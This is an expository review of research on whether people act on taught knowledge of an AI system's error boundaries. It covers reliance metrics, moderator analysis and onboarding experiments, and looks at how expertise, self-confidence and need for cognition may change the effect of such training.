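# How expertise, self-confidence and need for cognition affect whether people act on what they know about an AI's errors

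## Taught AI error boundaries and how the three traits are measured

People who know where an AI system tends to go wrong do not always act on that knowledge. For example, a farm adviser might sort photographs of leaves into diseased and healthy with the help of an image classifier, a program that suggests a label for each picture. Before the adviser starts, a trainer explains that the classifier is reliable on most photographs but poor on blurred ones. A week later, the adviser can still repeat this rule but accepts the classifier's suggestion of "healthy" for a blurred photograph.

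Three traits may help explain why another adviser with the same training might have stopped to look. Domain expertise is actual knowledge and skill in the task, here diagnosing plant disease. Self-confidence is a person's belief that their own answer is right. Need for cognition is a fairly stable tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. Few experiments have both taught people an AI's weak spots before they use it (called onboarding) and measured any of these traits. Much of the evidence therefore comes from studies that tried other ways to change how people use AI advice, or that gave people recommendations without any training.

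### The error boundary

The adviser's rule roughly describes the classifier's error boundary, the line between the kinds of cases an AI usually gets right and the kinds it usually gets wrong. The blurred photographs are the classifier's failure region, the group of cases it usually gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines the error boundary formally. A model h takes an input x and returns an output h(x). The error boundary is a function f that assigns "true" to the pair (x, h(x)) if the output is correct and "false" if it is not. Users form a mental model of this function from the features they can see, and when the two don't match, they trust wrong outputs or distrust right ones.

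Some error boundaries are easier to learn than others. Bansal and colleagues call a boundary parsimonious if a few features describe it, and stochastic if those features separate errors from successes only imperfectly. "Poor on blurred photographs" is parsimonious because it uses only one feature, and stochastic because the classifier still gets some blurred photographs right.

Bansal and colleagues studied how people learn such boundaries by having online workers inspect objects on a simulated assembly line with advice from an AI named Marvin. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing for overriding Marvin, so accepting made money on average only when Marvin was more than 80 percent likely to be right. Over many rounds, the average worker's earnings moved closer to those of a player who knew the boundary. One worker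 first learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and later realized that Marvin failed on every small circle.

These workers had to find the boundary themselves through immediate, paid feedback, which the farm adviser does not get. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, which probably makes the learning curve look better than it was. They generated the correct labels at random so that skill at the task could not help. This isolates the learning of the boundary but excludes domain expertise from the experiment.

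### Reliance and its two errors

Reliance is what a person does with AI advice, while trust is what they feel or say about it. A hurried adviser may distrust the classifier and follow it anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that people's ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily indicate whether they rely on the AI when they should.

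Reliance can go wrong in two directions. Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong. Underreliance is rejecting the AI when it is right and one's own answer is wrong. Invented counts for 100 leaf photographs show the scoring:

| | Classifier right (80) | Classifier wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser follows | 68 | 14 |
| Adviser rejects | 12 | 6 |

The overreliance rate is 14 out of 20, or 70 percent, and the underreliance rate is 12 out of 80, or 15 percent. Because there are only two possible labels, rejecting a wrong one means giving the right one. The adviser therefore labels 68 + 6 = 74 photographs correctly, compared with 80 for the classifier alone.

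Now suppose training makes the adviser warier of the classifier in general. They follow it on 60 of the 80 photographs it gets right and on 10 of the 20 it gets wrong. Overreliance falls from 70 to 50 percent, which would look like an improvement if it were the only measure, but underreliance rises from 15 to 25 percent and the number of correct labels drops from 74 to 70.

An adviser who acts on the taught rule would instead follow the classifier on sharp photographs and judge the blurred ones for themselves. If 30 of the photographs are blurred, and the classifier mislabels 15 of those and 5 of the sharp ones, the adviser gets 65 sharp photographs right by following it. If they also get two in three of the blurred ones right, their total is 85. Even this adviser will probably sometimes reject a correct answer, because the classifier still labels half the blurred photographs correctly.

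The table doesn't show what the adviser would have answered alone. Suppose the adviser labels each photograph before seeing the advice, and is right on 56 of the 80 photographs the classifier gets right and 12 of the 20 it gets wrong. On the other 8 of those 20, the adviser and the classifier independently make the same mistake. So the advice led the adviser to abandon a right answer in only 6 of the 14 decisions counted as overreliance, assuming the adviser never changes a label that matches the classifier's.

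According to Raees and Papangelis, ten of the 22 experiments scored final decisions in the simpler way, and ten used a pair of ratios that count only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Relative self-reliance is how often the person kept their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong, here 6 of 12 cases. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right, here 12 of 24. For the adviser who became warier in general, the figures would be 10 of 12 and 4 of 24. This adviser keeps their own answers more often whether the AI is right or wrong, and has not become any better at telling good advice from bad.

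Calculating these ratios requires a first answer, given before the participant sees the AI's advice, and 20 of the 22 experiments collected one. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this step as a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they accept advice. Asking for a first answer, as studies of overreliance usually do, may therefore reduce the overreliance they measure.

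Their experiment also shows that people who know the AI's error boundary and reject its bad advice still need to find a better answer. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a photographed meal from a list of about ten. When the AI was wrong, they rejected its suggestion but picked another wrong ingredient in roughly a quarter of cases.

Other common measures ignore correctness. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people shift towards the AI's answer. Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 110 has moved a quarter of the way, so the weight is 0.25. A low weight is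 advice discounting only if the person should have relied more on the advice, which can't be determined from the weight alone.

### Moderators and predictors

The question of who acts on a taught boundary is about moderators, which are characteristics that change the size or direction of an intervention's effect. The usual definition comes from psychiatry. In *Mediators and moderators of treatment effects in randomized clinical trials*, Kraemer, Wilson and colleagues (2002) described moderators as identifying on whom, and under what circumstances, treatments have different effects. A predictor, by contrast, is associated with better or worse outcomes whichever treatment people get.

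Suppose training lowers overreliance from 60 to 40 percent among novices and from 40 to 20 percent among experts. Expertise predicts overreliance here, because experts overrely less with or without training, but it does not moderate the effect of training, because both groups improve by 20 percentage points. If experts had improved only from 40 to 35 percent, expertise would moderate the effect. If their overreliance had risen from 40 to 50 percent while novices improved, the result would be a crossover interaction, in which the same training moves two groups in opposite directions. Whether expertise counts as a moderator can also depend on the scale. In the first example, training cut overreliance by half among experts and by a third among novices, so its effect differs between the groups when measured as a ratio but not when measured in percentage points.

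An interaction test checks whether such a difference between groups is larger than chance would produce. Finding a significant effect among experts but not among novices is not enough to show that the groups differ. *Personalised psychotherapy in primary care*, a study that matched patients with depression to therapies, makes the same point about analysing each treatment separately, because only the interaction can show that a characteristic makes one treatment work better than another.

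Testing for moderation takes a large sample. With two equal groups, each group's effect is estimated from half the participants, which doubles its variance, so the difference between the two effects has four times the variance of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes about four times as many people. The experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis had 309 participants on average, often spread over several conditions, so failing to find moderation in a study of that size is weak evidence that none exists. Positive findings also need care. The textbook chapter *Moderators and mediators of intervention effects* warns that most moderator analyses are exploratory and need replication in a new sample.

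Researchers should measure a moderator before the intervention, because the intervention may change it. Buçinca and colleagues gave their need for cognition questionnaire after the first block of tasks, which is probably harmless for a stable trait. Measuring self-confidence that late would be riskier, because a lesson on an AI's errors could easily raise it.

### Measuring expertise

Researchers have identified experts by credentials, years on the job, accuracy on the task and self-rating. The first two are the most common in radiology. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* cites a meta-analysis of eye-tracking research in which six of eight radiology studies used professional level, years of experience or both. But a senior radiologist may have earned the title through broad medical knowledge and be unremarkable at reading a particular kind of image.

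Kücking, Hübner and Busch (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, compared several of these measures. They showed 30 wound photographs to 481 clinicians in Germany, who judged without AI advice whether moisture had softened the skin. Clinicians with a relevant qualification were right 85 percent of the time, and those without one 73 percent. Clinicians with more than five years of work experience were also more accurate than those with less, at 80 percent compared with 73. But once the analysis controlled for qualification and self-confidence, neither years of experience nor a career focus on wound care predicted accuracy. All the factors together explained 24 percent of the variation in accuracy. The photographs were clear cases on which a specialist panel had agreed unanimously, so experience might matter more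 in harder cases.

Self-ratings measure perceived expertise, or how expert people believe they are, regardless of their accuracy. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) asked 123 specialists in fields such as medicine and ecology to rate themselves and each other before answering factual questions. Self-ratings and colleagues' ratings agreed closely (a correlation of 0.85), even in groups where most people had just met. Colleagues' ratings did not significantly predict accuracy in any of the six workshops. With 13 to 25 people per workshop and at most ten questions each, the study could have missed a moderate relationship, and after discussion, higher-rated people tended to be more accurate in five of the six workshops. Even so, the study gives little support for treating reputation as a measure of skill.

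People also rate themselves against those around them. *Human Cognitive Neuroscience as It Is Taught* reports a test of research methods in which respondents with a first degree in a methods subject who called themselves "no expert" scored 86 percent. Self-described experts from biology scored 83 percent, and those from psychology scored 79 percent. An experiment on AI advice that sorted these people by self-rating would put some of its strongest participants in the novice group. This is a risk in existing research on reliance, which Raees and Papangelis found mostly measures expertise through self-reports. They also found that 20 of their 22 experiments recruited lay people or crowd workers.

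### Measuring self-confidence

Self-confidence can concern a single answer, a task or a person's life in general. For single answers, participants rate how sure they are of each decision. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) uses such ratings and counts a decision as high-confidence if its rating is above the sample's median. "High" therefore depends on who took part, and two nearly identical ratings can fall into different groups. Kücking and colleagues measured confidence in a task by asking clinicians for one rating, on a ten-point scale, of how well they thought they could detect the condition.

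General questionnaires measure confidence without reference to a particular task. *Confidence—More a Personality or Ability Trait?* combines a six-item scale of general self-confidence with a ten-item scale of self-efficacy, the belief that one can overcome problems and reach goals. Such general measures overlap only partly with measures of confidence in a specific task. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* compares people's average confidence across four unrelated tasks, including a memory test and a visual test, and reports correlations between 0.21 and 0.39 for all but one pair. Some people are more confident whatever the task, but correlations of this size mean that confidence in one task accounts for at most about 15 percent of the variation in confidence in another. A general questionnaire is therefore a poor guide to how sure the farm adviser feels about one blurred leaf.

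Another measure is the number of questions people think they got right minus the number they actually got right. *Knowing About Knowing* calls this self-assessment. It relates to calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, but it mixes two of the three traits, self-confidence and expertise. If two people both guess that they answered eight questions correctly, but one answered seven correctly and the other four, they get scores of one and four even though their confidence is the same.

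### Measuring need for cognition

The standard need-for-cognition questionnaire goes back to Cacioppo and Petty's *The need for cognition* (1982). They wrote 45 statements and kept the 34 that best separated university teachers, whom they expected to score high, from assembly-line workers, whom they expected to score low. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them. One statement is about preferring complex problems to simple ones, and another is about enjoying the search for new solutions. Others are scored in reverse, such as one about avoiding situations that will probably require deep thought.

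A later 18-item version of the need for cognition scale correlates at 0.95 with the original. Coelho, Hanel and Wolf (2018), in *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition*, cut it to six items, which take about 43 seconds to answer instead of 115 and are nearly as reliable. A large replication project that used six unvalidated items failed to reproduce a classic result about need for cognition and the persuasiveness of strong arguments, but other researchers then reproduced it with all 18. Buçinca and colleagues used only four items, and when an AI experiment with so few finds no moderation by need for cognition, the questionnaire may be the reason.

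The need for cognition scale measures how motivated people are to think, which is only weakly related to how well they do it. In *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence*, Schweitzer, Lindenberg and colleagues (2025) pooled studies of need for cognition and a closely related trait. They found a correlation of 0.18 with reasoning on unfamiliar problems, across some 25,000 people, and 0.26 with acquired knowledge. An adviser with a high score may study the blurred leaf for two minutes and still misjudge it. Coelho and colleagues found a correlation of 0.30 between need for cognition and level of education. A difference between high and low scorers in an AI experiment may therefore be partly due to education, unless the researchers also measured education.

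## How a taught rule becomes a decision, and where people differ

The farm adviser can repeat the rule about blurred photographs but still accepts the label "healthy" for one, which could happen for several reasons. They may have thought the photograph was sharp enough for the rule not to apply. Or they may have remembered the rule but let the classifier decide anyway, because they doubted their own judgment or were in a hurry. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) present a mathematical model that helps to tell these failures apart by describing how people go from training examples to decisions about relying on an AI.

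### A learned rule with a habit behind it

In the model, a person who receives a case first decides whether to use the AI's answer. The letter r stands for this decision:

final answer = the AI's answer if r = 1, or the person's own answer if r = 0

During onboarding, the person sees a set of teaching examples and draws a lesson from each, either "use the AI on cases like this" or "answer cases like this yourself". When a new case arrives, they look for teaching examples that resemble it:

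r = the lesson of the similar examples, if there are any

r = g0, if there are none

Here g0 is the person's habit, meaning what they would have done without training. An example counts as similar if K(new case, example) > γ, where K measures how alike the two cases seem to the person and γ is a threshold the person sets for each example, usually without being aware of it. The higher the threshold, the more closely a new case must resemble the example before the person applies its lesson. If similar examples carry conflicting lessons, the decision is made by a vote in which each example is weighted by its K. Mozannar and colleagues based this part on research in cognitive science, which suggests that people make complex decisions by recalling similar past experiences.

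For the habit, they suggest a simple form:

g0 = 1 if P(own answer is wrong) ≥ ε, and g0 = 0 otherwise

People hand a case to the AI when their own chance of error reaches some threshold ε, which might be the AI's overall error rate. This fits Raees and Papangelis's review, which describes how people who lack expertise rely too much on AI advice, especially as tasks become more complex.

Suppose the adviser's training included one very blurred leaf, and the new photograph is only slightly out of focus. An adviser with a high γ doesn't treat the two cases as similar and falls back on habit, which looks to an observer the same as forgetting the rule.

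In the model, the right lesson also depends on the learner. A person should use the AI on a given kind of case if their own expected error is at least as large as the AI's. If a classifier is right on 70 percent of slightly blurred photographs, a person who is right on 60 percent should accept its labels, and one who is right on 80 percent should not. The two people therefore need different rules for when to use the AI, even though its error boundary is the same for both.

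Simulations by Mozannar and colleagues suggest that choosing good teaching examples depends much more on knowing where the learner makes mistakes than on knowing the learner's initial habit. The simulated learners behaved exactly as the paper's model of learning assumes, and they started with a poor habit. The benchmark was a decision-maker who always picked whichever of the person and the AI was less likely to be wrong. Without training, the learners' accuracy was 16.7 points below this benchmark. After 30 examples chosen with full knowledge of the learner, the gap was 6.4 points. It was 6.9 points when the examples were chosen without knowing the learner's habit, and 13.5 points when they were chosen without knowing where the learner made mistakes. A rough idea of the learner's skill was enough, since errors of up to 25 percentage points in the assumed error rates did no noticeable harm.

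### Where the three traits could enter

Mozannar and colleagues do not discuss how learners differ in expertise, self-confidence or need for cognition, so what follows is an interpretation of their model and not something they tested.

Domain expertise changes a person's true error rate, so it affects both which lesson is right for them and what happens after they decide to answer for themselves. Two people can apply the same rule equally well and get different results because one person's own answers are more accurate.

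Self-confidence changes a person's perceived error rate. People can't look up their own chance of being wrong on a particular leaf, so their habit relies on a guess. An adviser who overestimates their skill will keep too many cases, and one who underestimates it will hand over too many. In the model, this affects only cases that no lesson covers, because a lesson replaces the habit completely. Real people may let strong doubt or strong confidence override a lesson that plainly applies.

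Need for cognition could change how much effort people put into learning and applying the rule. It takes thought to work out what a teaching example has in common with others and to check each new case against the lessons. People who dislike that work may write a vague lesson, or eventually stop checking and go back to their habit. The model has no term for effort, so this trait is the hardest to place in it.

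If this interpretation is right, each trait would change the effect of training at a different step in the decision. Expertise would matter most in cases where people following the rule have to answer for themselves, and self-confidence in cases where it is unclear whether the rule applies. Need for cognition would affect how often people consult the rule at all.

### What a rule is worth to an expert and a novice

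Suppose an AI is right on 95 percent of cases in its reliable region, which holds 80 percent of all cases, and on 40 percent in its failure region, which holds the rest. Overall, it is right on 84 percent. An expert is right on 85 percent of cases and a novice on 60 percent, and for simplicity their accuracy is the same in both regions. The rule is to follow the AI in the reliable region and to answer for oneself in the failure region.

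| Right answers per 100 cases | Always ignores the AI | Always follows the AI | Applies the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 85 | 84 | 93 |
| Novice | 60 | 84 | 88 |

Everyone who applies the rule gets 76 right answers from the AI in the reliable region. The expert gets 17 of the remaining 20 right, and the novice gets 12.

How much each person gains from the rule depends on how they used the AI before learning it. If the habit threshold ε equals the AI's error rate of 16 percent, the expert, whose own error rate is 15 percent, will ignore the AI, and the novice, whose error rate is 40 percent, will always follow it. The rule raises the expert from 85 right to 93 and the novice from 84 to 88, so the expert gains twice as much. An overconfident novice who believes they are wrong only 10 percent of the time will ignore the AI and get 60 right. The rule would raise this novice's score by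 28, the largest gain in the table.

For someone who always followed the AI, the gain from the rule is the failure region's share of cases multiplied by the difference between their own accuracy there and the AI's. For the novice, that is 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.40), or 4 more correct cases in 100. If the novice were right on only 30 percent of cases in the failure region, the rule would lower their total from 84 to 82, and they would do better to keep following the AI even though they know it is unreliable. Experts can also lose much of their advantage, because cases that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too. If the expert's accuracy in the failure region fell to 60 percent, they would gain no more than the novice from overriding the AI there.

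A rule can therefore look worth teaching and still help a particular user very little. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) judge a candidate rule by its coverage and its error ratio. Coverage is the share of the AI's errors that the rule captures, and the error ratio is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones among the cases the rule describes. In the example, the AI makes 12 of its 16 errors in the failure region, so coverage is 75 percent. The error ratio is 12 to 8, or 1.5, three times the cut-off they used. Neither measure reflects how well the user would do without the AI.

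The effort of applying a rule can cancel out a small gain in accuracy. Suppose a right answer is worth $1 to the person, working out an answer costs them 10 cents' worth of effort, and checking which region a case belongs to costs 2 cents' worth. Over 100 cases, the novice who used to follow the AI every time gains $4 from better answers. But checking all the cases now costs them $2 and answering 20 of them costs another $2, so they are no better off than before. If they mind the effort more than that, they are better off ignoring the rule.

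The rule saves effort for the expert who used to ignore the AI. They spend $2 worth of effort on checking but save $8 worth because they no longer have to work out 80 of the answers. With the $8 they gain from better answers, they come out $14 ahead. The rule adds effort for people who relied on the AI too much and reduces it for people who relied on it too little, whatever their expertise. These figures depend on low stakes. If a right answer were worth $10, the novice would gain $40 for the same $4 of effort. In many jobs, though, the adviser does the extra work while someone else, such as the farmer whose crop is at risk, gets most of that benefit.

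### Half of the trainees learned the rule

Mozannar and colleagues tested their training on crowdworkers, with 50 people in each of three conditions. Participants answered questions about pairs of Wikipedia passages from which the researchers had removed a supporting sentence, and they could press a button to let a simulated AI answer instead. The questions covered 11 topics, such as plants, soccer and politics, and the AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others.

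Participants trained on nine examples, each on a different topic. For each one, they answered the question, found out whether they and the AI were right, looked at two related examples and a list of typical words, and wrote down a lesson. A correct lesson had the form "the AI is bad at questions about plants". They then answered 15 test questions without feedback, seven on topics where the AI was right and eight on topics where it was wrong. Their lessons stayed on the screen, but they could not see the AI's answer before choosing it, so they had to rely on what they had learned.

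Only 25 of the 50 trained participants wrote the right lessons. Another 14 wrote lessons that were too broad or too narrow, or that concerned the type of question instead of the topic, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. The researchers classified the lessons without looking at test results. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by how closely the words matched the correct answer:

| Trained participants | All questions | Questions given to the AI | Questions answered alone | Share given to the AI |
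|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right lessons | 62.8 | 53.4 | 73.9 | 53.3% |
| Other lessons | 53.5 | 50.0 | 60.6 | 58.9% |

Even the people who had written the right lessons scored only 53.4 on the questions they gave to the AI. Someone who applied the rule perfectly would score about 100, because they would only use the AI on topics where it is always right, while someone who handed over questions at random would score about 47. Judging from their averages, the people who had written the right lessons handed over about eight of the 15 questions, including roughly four of the seven that the AI would get right and four of the eight that it would get wrong. The two topics missing from the training don't explain this, since the trained group as a whole scored only 51.4 on questions they gave to the AI about topics they had studied.

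Mozannar and colleagues conclude that people may misapply a rule even when they know it and can see it on the screen. Some participants probably failed to match a question to its topic. Others may have recognized the topic, found the question too hard or tedious, and pressed the button anyway. This second group would not fit the model, in which people always follow a lesson that applies instead of their habit. It is impossible to tell the two groups apart in this experiment because nobody asked participants which lesson they thought applied to each question.

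The researchers did not assign lesson quality at random, so the lessons may not have caused the 9-point difference in overall scores. People who wrote good lessons may have been better readers or more careful workers. Participants with the right lessons scored 13 points higher on the questions they answered alone, which supports this explanation and accounts for about two-thirds of the overall difference. Knowing the AI's weak topics helps people decide which questions to answer, but it should not make them better at answering, unless those topics happened to be easier for people.

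People were randomly assigned to the training methods. A second group studied examples in which the program LIME had highlighted the words that mattered most to the AI's answer, without the related examples or the word lists. Only 14 of these 50 people wrote the right lessons, and the group scored 52.9 overall, compared with 58.2 for the main training. The main training therefore produced more right lessons and probably better results. A third group had no training and scored 57.6, almost the same as the main training group, but they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

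Before the experiment, the researchers asked participants about their age, gender, education, knowledge of AI and how often they read Wikipedia, but did not report results by any of these. They did not measure self-confidence or need for cognition. They also did not measure how well participants did without an AI, so the study can't show whether better readers gained more from training.

### Rules written by a language model

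Half of the trainees had failed to write a usable rule, so the next step was to write the rules for them. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) developed an algorithm that searches for groups of cases in which people rely on an AI when they shouldn't, or ignore it when they should use it. A language model then describes each group in a sentence. Trainees practise on an example from each group, get feedback, read the description and accompanying advice, and later repeat the lessons they got wrong.

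One task was to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from a car. The other was to answer multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as sociology and marketing, with help from GPT-3.5. The traffic-light study had 50 participants per condition.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no onboarding | 77.2% | 75.0% |
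| Person with AI, after onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |

Onboarding significantly raised accuracy on the traffic lights, by 5.4 percentage points, but did not raise it on the exam questions. It also cut the time per photograph from 7.8 to 5.9 seconds. Participants with onboarding pressed the button to use the AI's answer on 25.5 percent of photographs, compared with 16.5 percent for those without it. Like the expert in the worked example, participants with onboarding may have saved effort by relying on the AI more often.

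It is less certain that the rules themselves produced the gain. One rule essentially described daytime streets in various weather with cars, pedestrians, traffic lights and signs, which covers a large share of city driving. Another group got only practice and feedback, on examples that a different algorithm had chosen, and reached 80.4 percent. That was not significantly better than no onboarding, but it was also too close to the 82.6 percent reached with full training to show that full training was better.

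The researchers also tried showing the relevant rule and its advice next to each case while people worked. On the traffic lights, people who had both this and onboarding were 79.9 percent accurate, lower than those who had onboarding alone. On the exam questions, people who saw the advice without onboarding were right 69.8 percent of the time, about 5 points less than those who had neither. The participants in 2021 also had their lessons on the screen, so forgetting the rule is probably not the main problem.

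Onboarding may have failed on the exam questions for at least three reasons. Mozannar and colleagues point to the wide gap between people and the AI. As in the worked example, a person who is right on 53 percent of questions gains only 3 correct answers in 100 by taking over a subject where the AI is right half the time. They also note that GPT-3.5's explanations often included statements of uncertainty, so participants had a warning even without training. Third, the rules may have been poor. When Stringham and colleagues checked how well the algorithm could recover GPT-3.5's known weak subjects in mathematics and health, its descriptions scored between 2.4 and 3.1 on a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match).

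All trainees on a task were taught the same rules. For the traffic-light task, the researchers first observed 25 people working with and without the AI, then used these people's errors and habits to decide what to teach. The rules therefore suited an average participant. The researchers suggest adapting the rules to the individual but did not test this. They also recorded participants' age, gender and knowledge of AI, but did not report whether any group gained more from the training.

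### Few onboarding results by user trait

Two recent experiments tested for moderation, but neither taught people an error boundary. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found that perceived expertise changed how people responded when an AI withheld advice. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) did not find that need for cognition or confidence changed the effect of feedback meant to make people reflect on their own thinking.

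Among onboarding studies from 2025 and 2026, only a small experiment by Stringham and colleagues clearly breaks down its results by a characteristic of the user. It repeated the exam-question training with a different measure of success. Stringham and colleagues argued that accuracy is a poor test of whether people have learned an error boundary, because someone who knows that the AI will probably fail may still use it if they can't answer the question themselves. So they asked 20 participants whether they would use the AI on each of 20 questions, and scored how well these choices predicted its successes and failures. After training, 18 of the 20 participants did better on the same questions. People without graduate training in computer science improved by 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those with it by 0.11.

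Stringham and colleagues take this as a sign that people who are less familiar with language models have more to gain from onboarding. That is plausible, since these people probably start with less accurate ideas about what the models can do. But the paper reports no interaction test, and the effect size it gives for the whole group implies that the difference of 0.09 is at most about 1.2 times its standard error, when significance in a sample of this size would require about 2.1 times. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, and there was no untrained group for comparison. The trait is also familiarity with AI rather than expertise in sociology or marketing, which would determine how well people could answer once they had decided not to use the AI.

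The results for individual subjects show more about how rules go wrong. For questions about global facts, participants correctly anticipated the AI's failures 13 percent of the time before training and 87 percent after it. For questions about moral scenarios, the figure fell from 64 to 12 percent, and for machine learning from 50 to 8 percent. The training had explicitly named nearly all the subjects in which people improved. In the subjects where they got worse, they seem to have matched questions to descriptions that did not clearly apply. In the rule-and-habit model, they had set γ too low and applied a lesson to cases it did not fit.

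## Why domain experts discount AI advice

Domain experts have a reputation for not using good advice or good rules, which is the opposite of the mistake Stringham and colleagues' trainees made. Almost all the evidence for this comes from studies that gave participants advice without teaching them where the adviser tended to go wrong.

### Baseball fans and security professionals

An early version of the claim that experts discount advice concerned a simple decision rule. In *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) asked people to pick which of several baseball players had won a most valuable player award, and gave them a rule that picked the winner most of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball used the rule less than people with moderate knowledge, and got fewer answers right despite being more confident.

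The baseball study is closer to onboarding than most later work, because participants had an explicit rule and chose in each case whether to apply it. But that rule supplied the answer, so anyone who trusted it could stop thinking. With a rule about where an AI fails, people have to use their own judgement in those cases, and their knowledge should help.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared 70 national security professionals, most of them US government employees or contractors, with 301 online workers. Everyone guessed a person's weight from a photograph and estimated the probability of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a Western country would impose sanctions over a cyber attack that year, and that Britain would formally start leaving the EU by July 2017. Everyone then saw the same advice and could revise their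 answers. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it came from people.

The professionals moved towards the advice by 0.6 of a standard deviation less than the lay people did. They also moved less than is usual in such experiments, which is about 30 percent. Lay people gave more weight to the algorithm than to human advisers. The professionals gave little weight to either, so they seem to have been reluctant to take advice in general rather than hostile to algorithms.

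Logg and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which here runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete certainty in the wrong outcome. Lay people and professionals were about equally accurate when the advice came from people, but lay people were more accurate when it came from the algorithm. The researchers attributed this difference to the professionals' discounting of advice.

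Three forecasts are weak evidence for that conclusion. The advice on Tesla was very good (0.08) and the advice on Britain was fair (0.42). But the advice on sanctions was a 12 percent chance of something that then happened, which scores 1.55, so people were right to discount it. Someone who copied all three forecasts would have averaged 0.68, worse than the 0.50 from answering "50 percent" every time.

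The two groups differed in more than expertise. For example, 67 of the 70 professionals were men, compared with about half of the lay people. Two of the four tasks, the photograph and the car forecast, had nothing to do with national security. If knowing a subject makes people discount advice on it, the gap between the groups should be wider on the other two tasks, but the main analysis pooled all four, so it can't show whether it was.

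### Hidden reasons, exceptions, blame and effort

People know the reasons for their own answer but rarely see an adviser's reasons. Yaniv and Kleinberger, in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), used this difference to explain egocentric discounting, the tendency to give one's own opinion more weight than its accuracy deserves.

Lay people also discount advice. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, participants moved 24 percent of the way towards the guess of one randomly chosen person, when moving halfway would have been best. They moved 34 percent of the way towards an algorithm that drew on 314 people's guesses, when they should have adopted its answer outright. Experts may discount advice more because they can think of more reasons for their own judgment. An experienced farm adviser looking at a leaf may notice the shape of the spots and remember last week's rain, while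 the classifier gives only the word "healthy".

If experts discount AI advice mainly because they can't see the AI's reasons, teaching them its error boundary should only partly help. They would readily answer for themselves in the failure region, as they were already inclined to do. Elsewhere, they would still reject the AI's answer whenever they had a good argument for a different one, because knowing how often the AI is right doesn't tell them why its answer is right in a particular case. Showing them the AI's reasons should help more.

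The evidence on that last point is mixed. Hood (2023), in a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, found that experienced professionals were more accurate when the AI's recommendations were easier to explain. Participants also reported relying more on those recommendations, but they did not.

Logg and colleagues also asked people to choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the choice was between an algorithm and another participant, 88 percent chose the algorithm. When it was between an algorithm and themselves, only 66 percent did. Hidden reasons can't explain this result either, because people chose before they had seen the information for the task or formed an answer, so they had no reasons for an answer yet. A general confidence in their own judgement is a more likely explanation.

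An expert may also accept a rule in principle but decide that the case at hand is an exception. The standard example, from the psychologist Paul Meehl, is a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema. Anyone who learns that the person has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. But clinicians see too many such exceptions, according to a summary of a 1989 article by Dawes, Faust and Meehl on CogSci Summaries, a website of notes on research papers. Experts also tend to consider different facts in each case and combine them differently, according to the site's summary of a 1991 review by Camerer and Johnson. This gives them many chances to find something special about a case.

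The psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested this kind of judgement by building, for each of 29 clinical psychologists, a formula that imitated how they diagnosed patients from test scores. Bishop and Trout report in *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules* that 26 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. They also point out that formulas with random weights beat experts, as long as each piece of information counted in the right direction. The psychologists' inconsistency in applying their own approach can therefore explain at most part of the formulas' advantage.

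A review of 136 studies compared formulas with human judgement. Formulas were clearly better in 64 studies, about equal to humans in another 64, and clearly worse in 8. Experts who overrule a formula therefore seldom improve on it, though they often do no worse.

In the rule-and-habit model, an expert who sees exceptions everywhere has a high γ, the threshold for treating a new case as similar to a teaching example. Such an expert would break a taught rule both where the AI tends to be right and where it tends to be wrong. They might reject a label on a sharp photograph because the leaf is an unusual variety, then accept one on a blurred photograph because the spots are still visible. If experts instead discounted advice because they couldn't see the AI's reasons, they would make mistakes mainly on the sharp photographs.

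Teaching may make people more willing to follow decision rules. *Education increases decision-rule use* found that people who watched an educational video on evidence-based decision-making used a rule more when they predicted others' performance. However, the video made the general case for such rules and did not teach people where an AI goes wrong.

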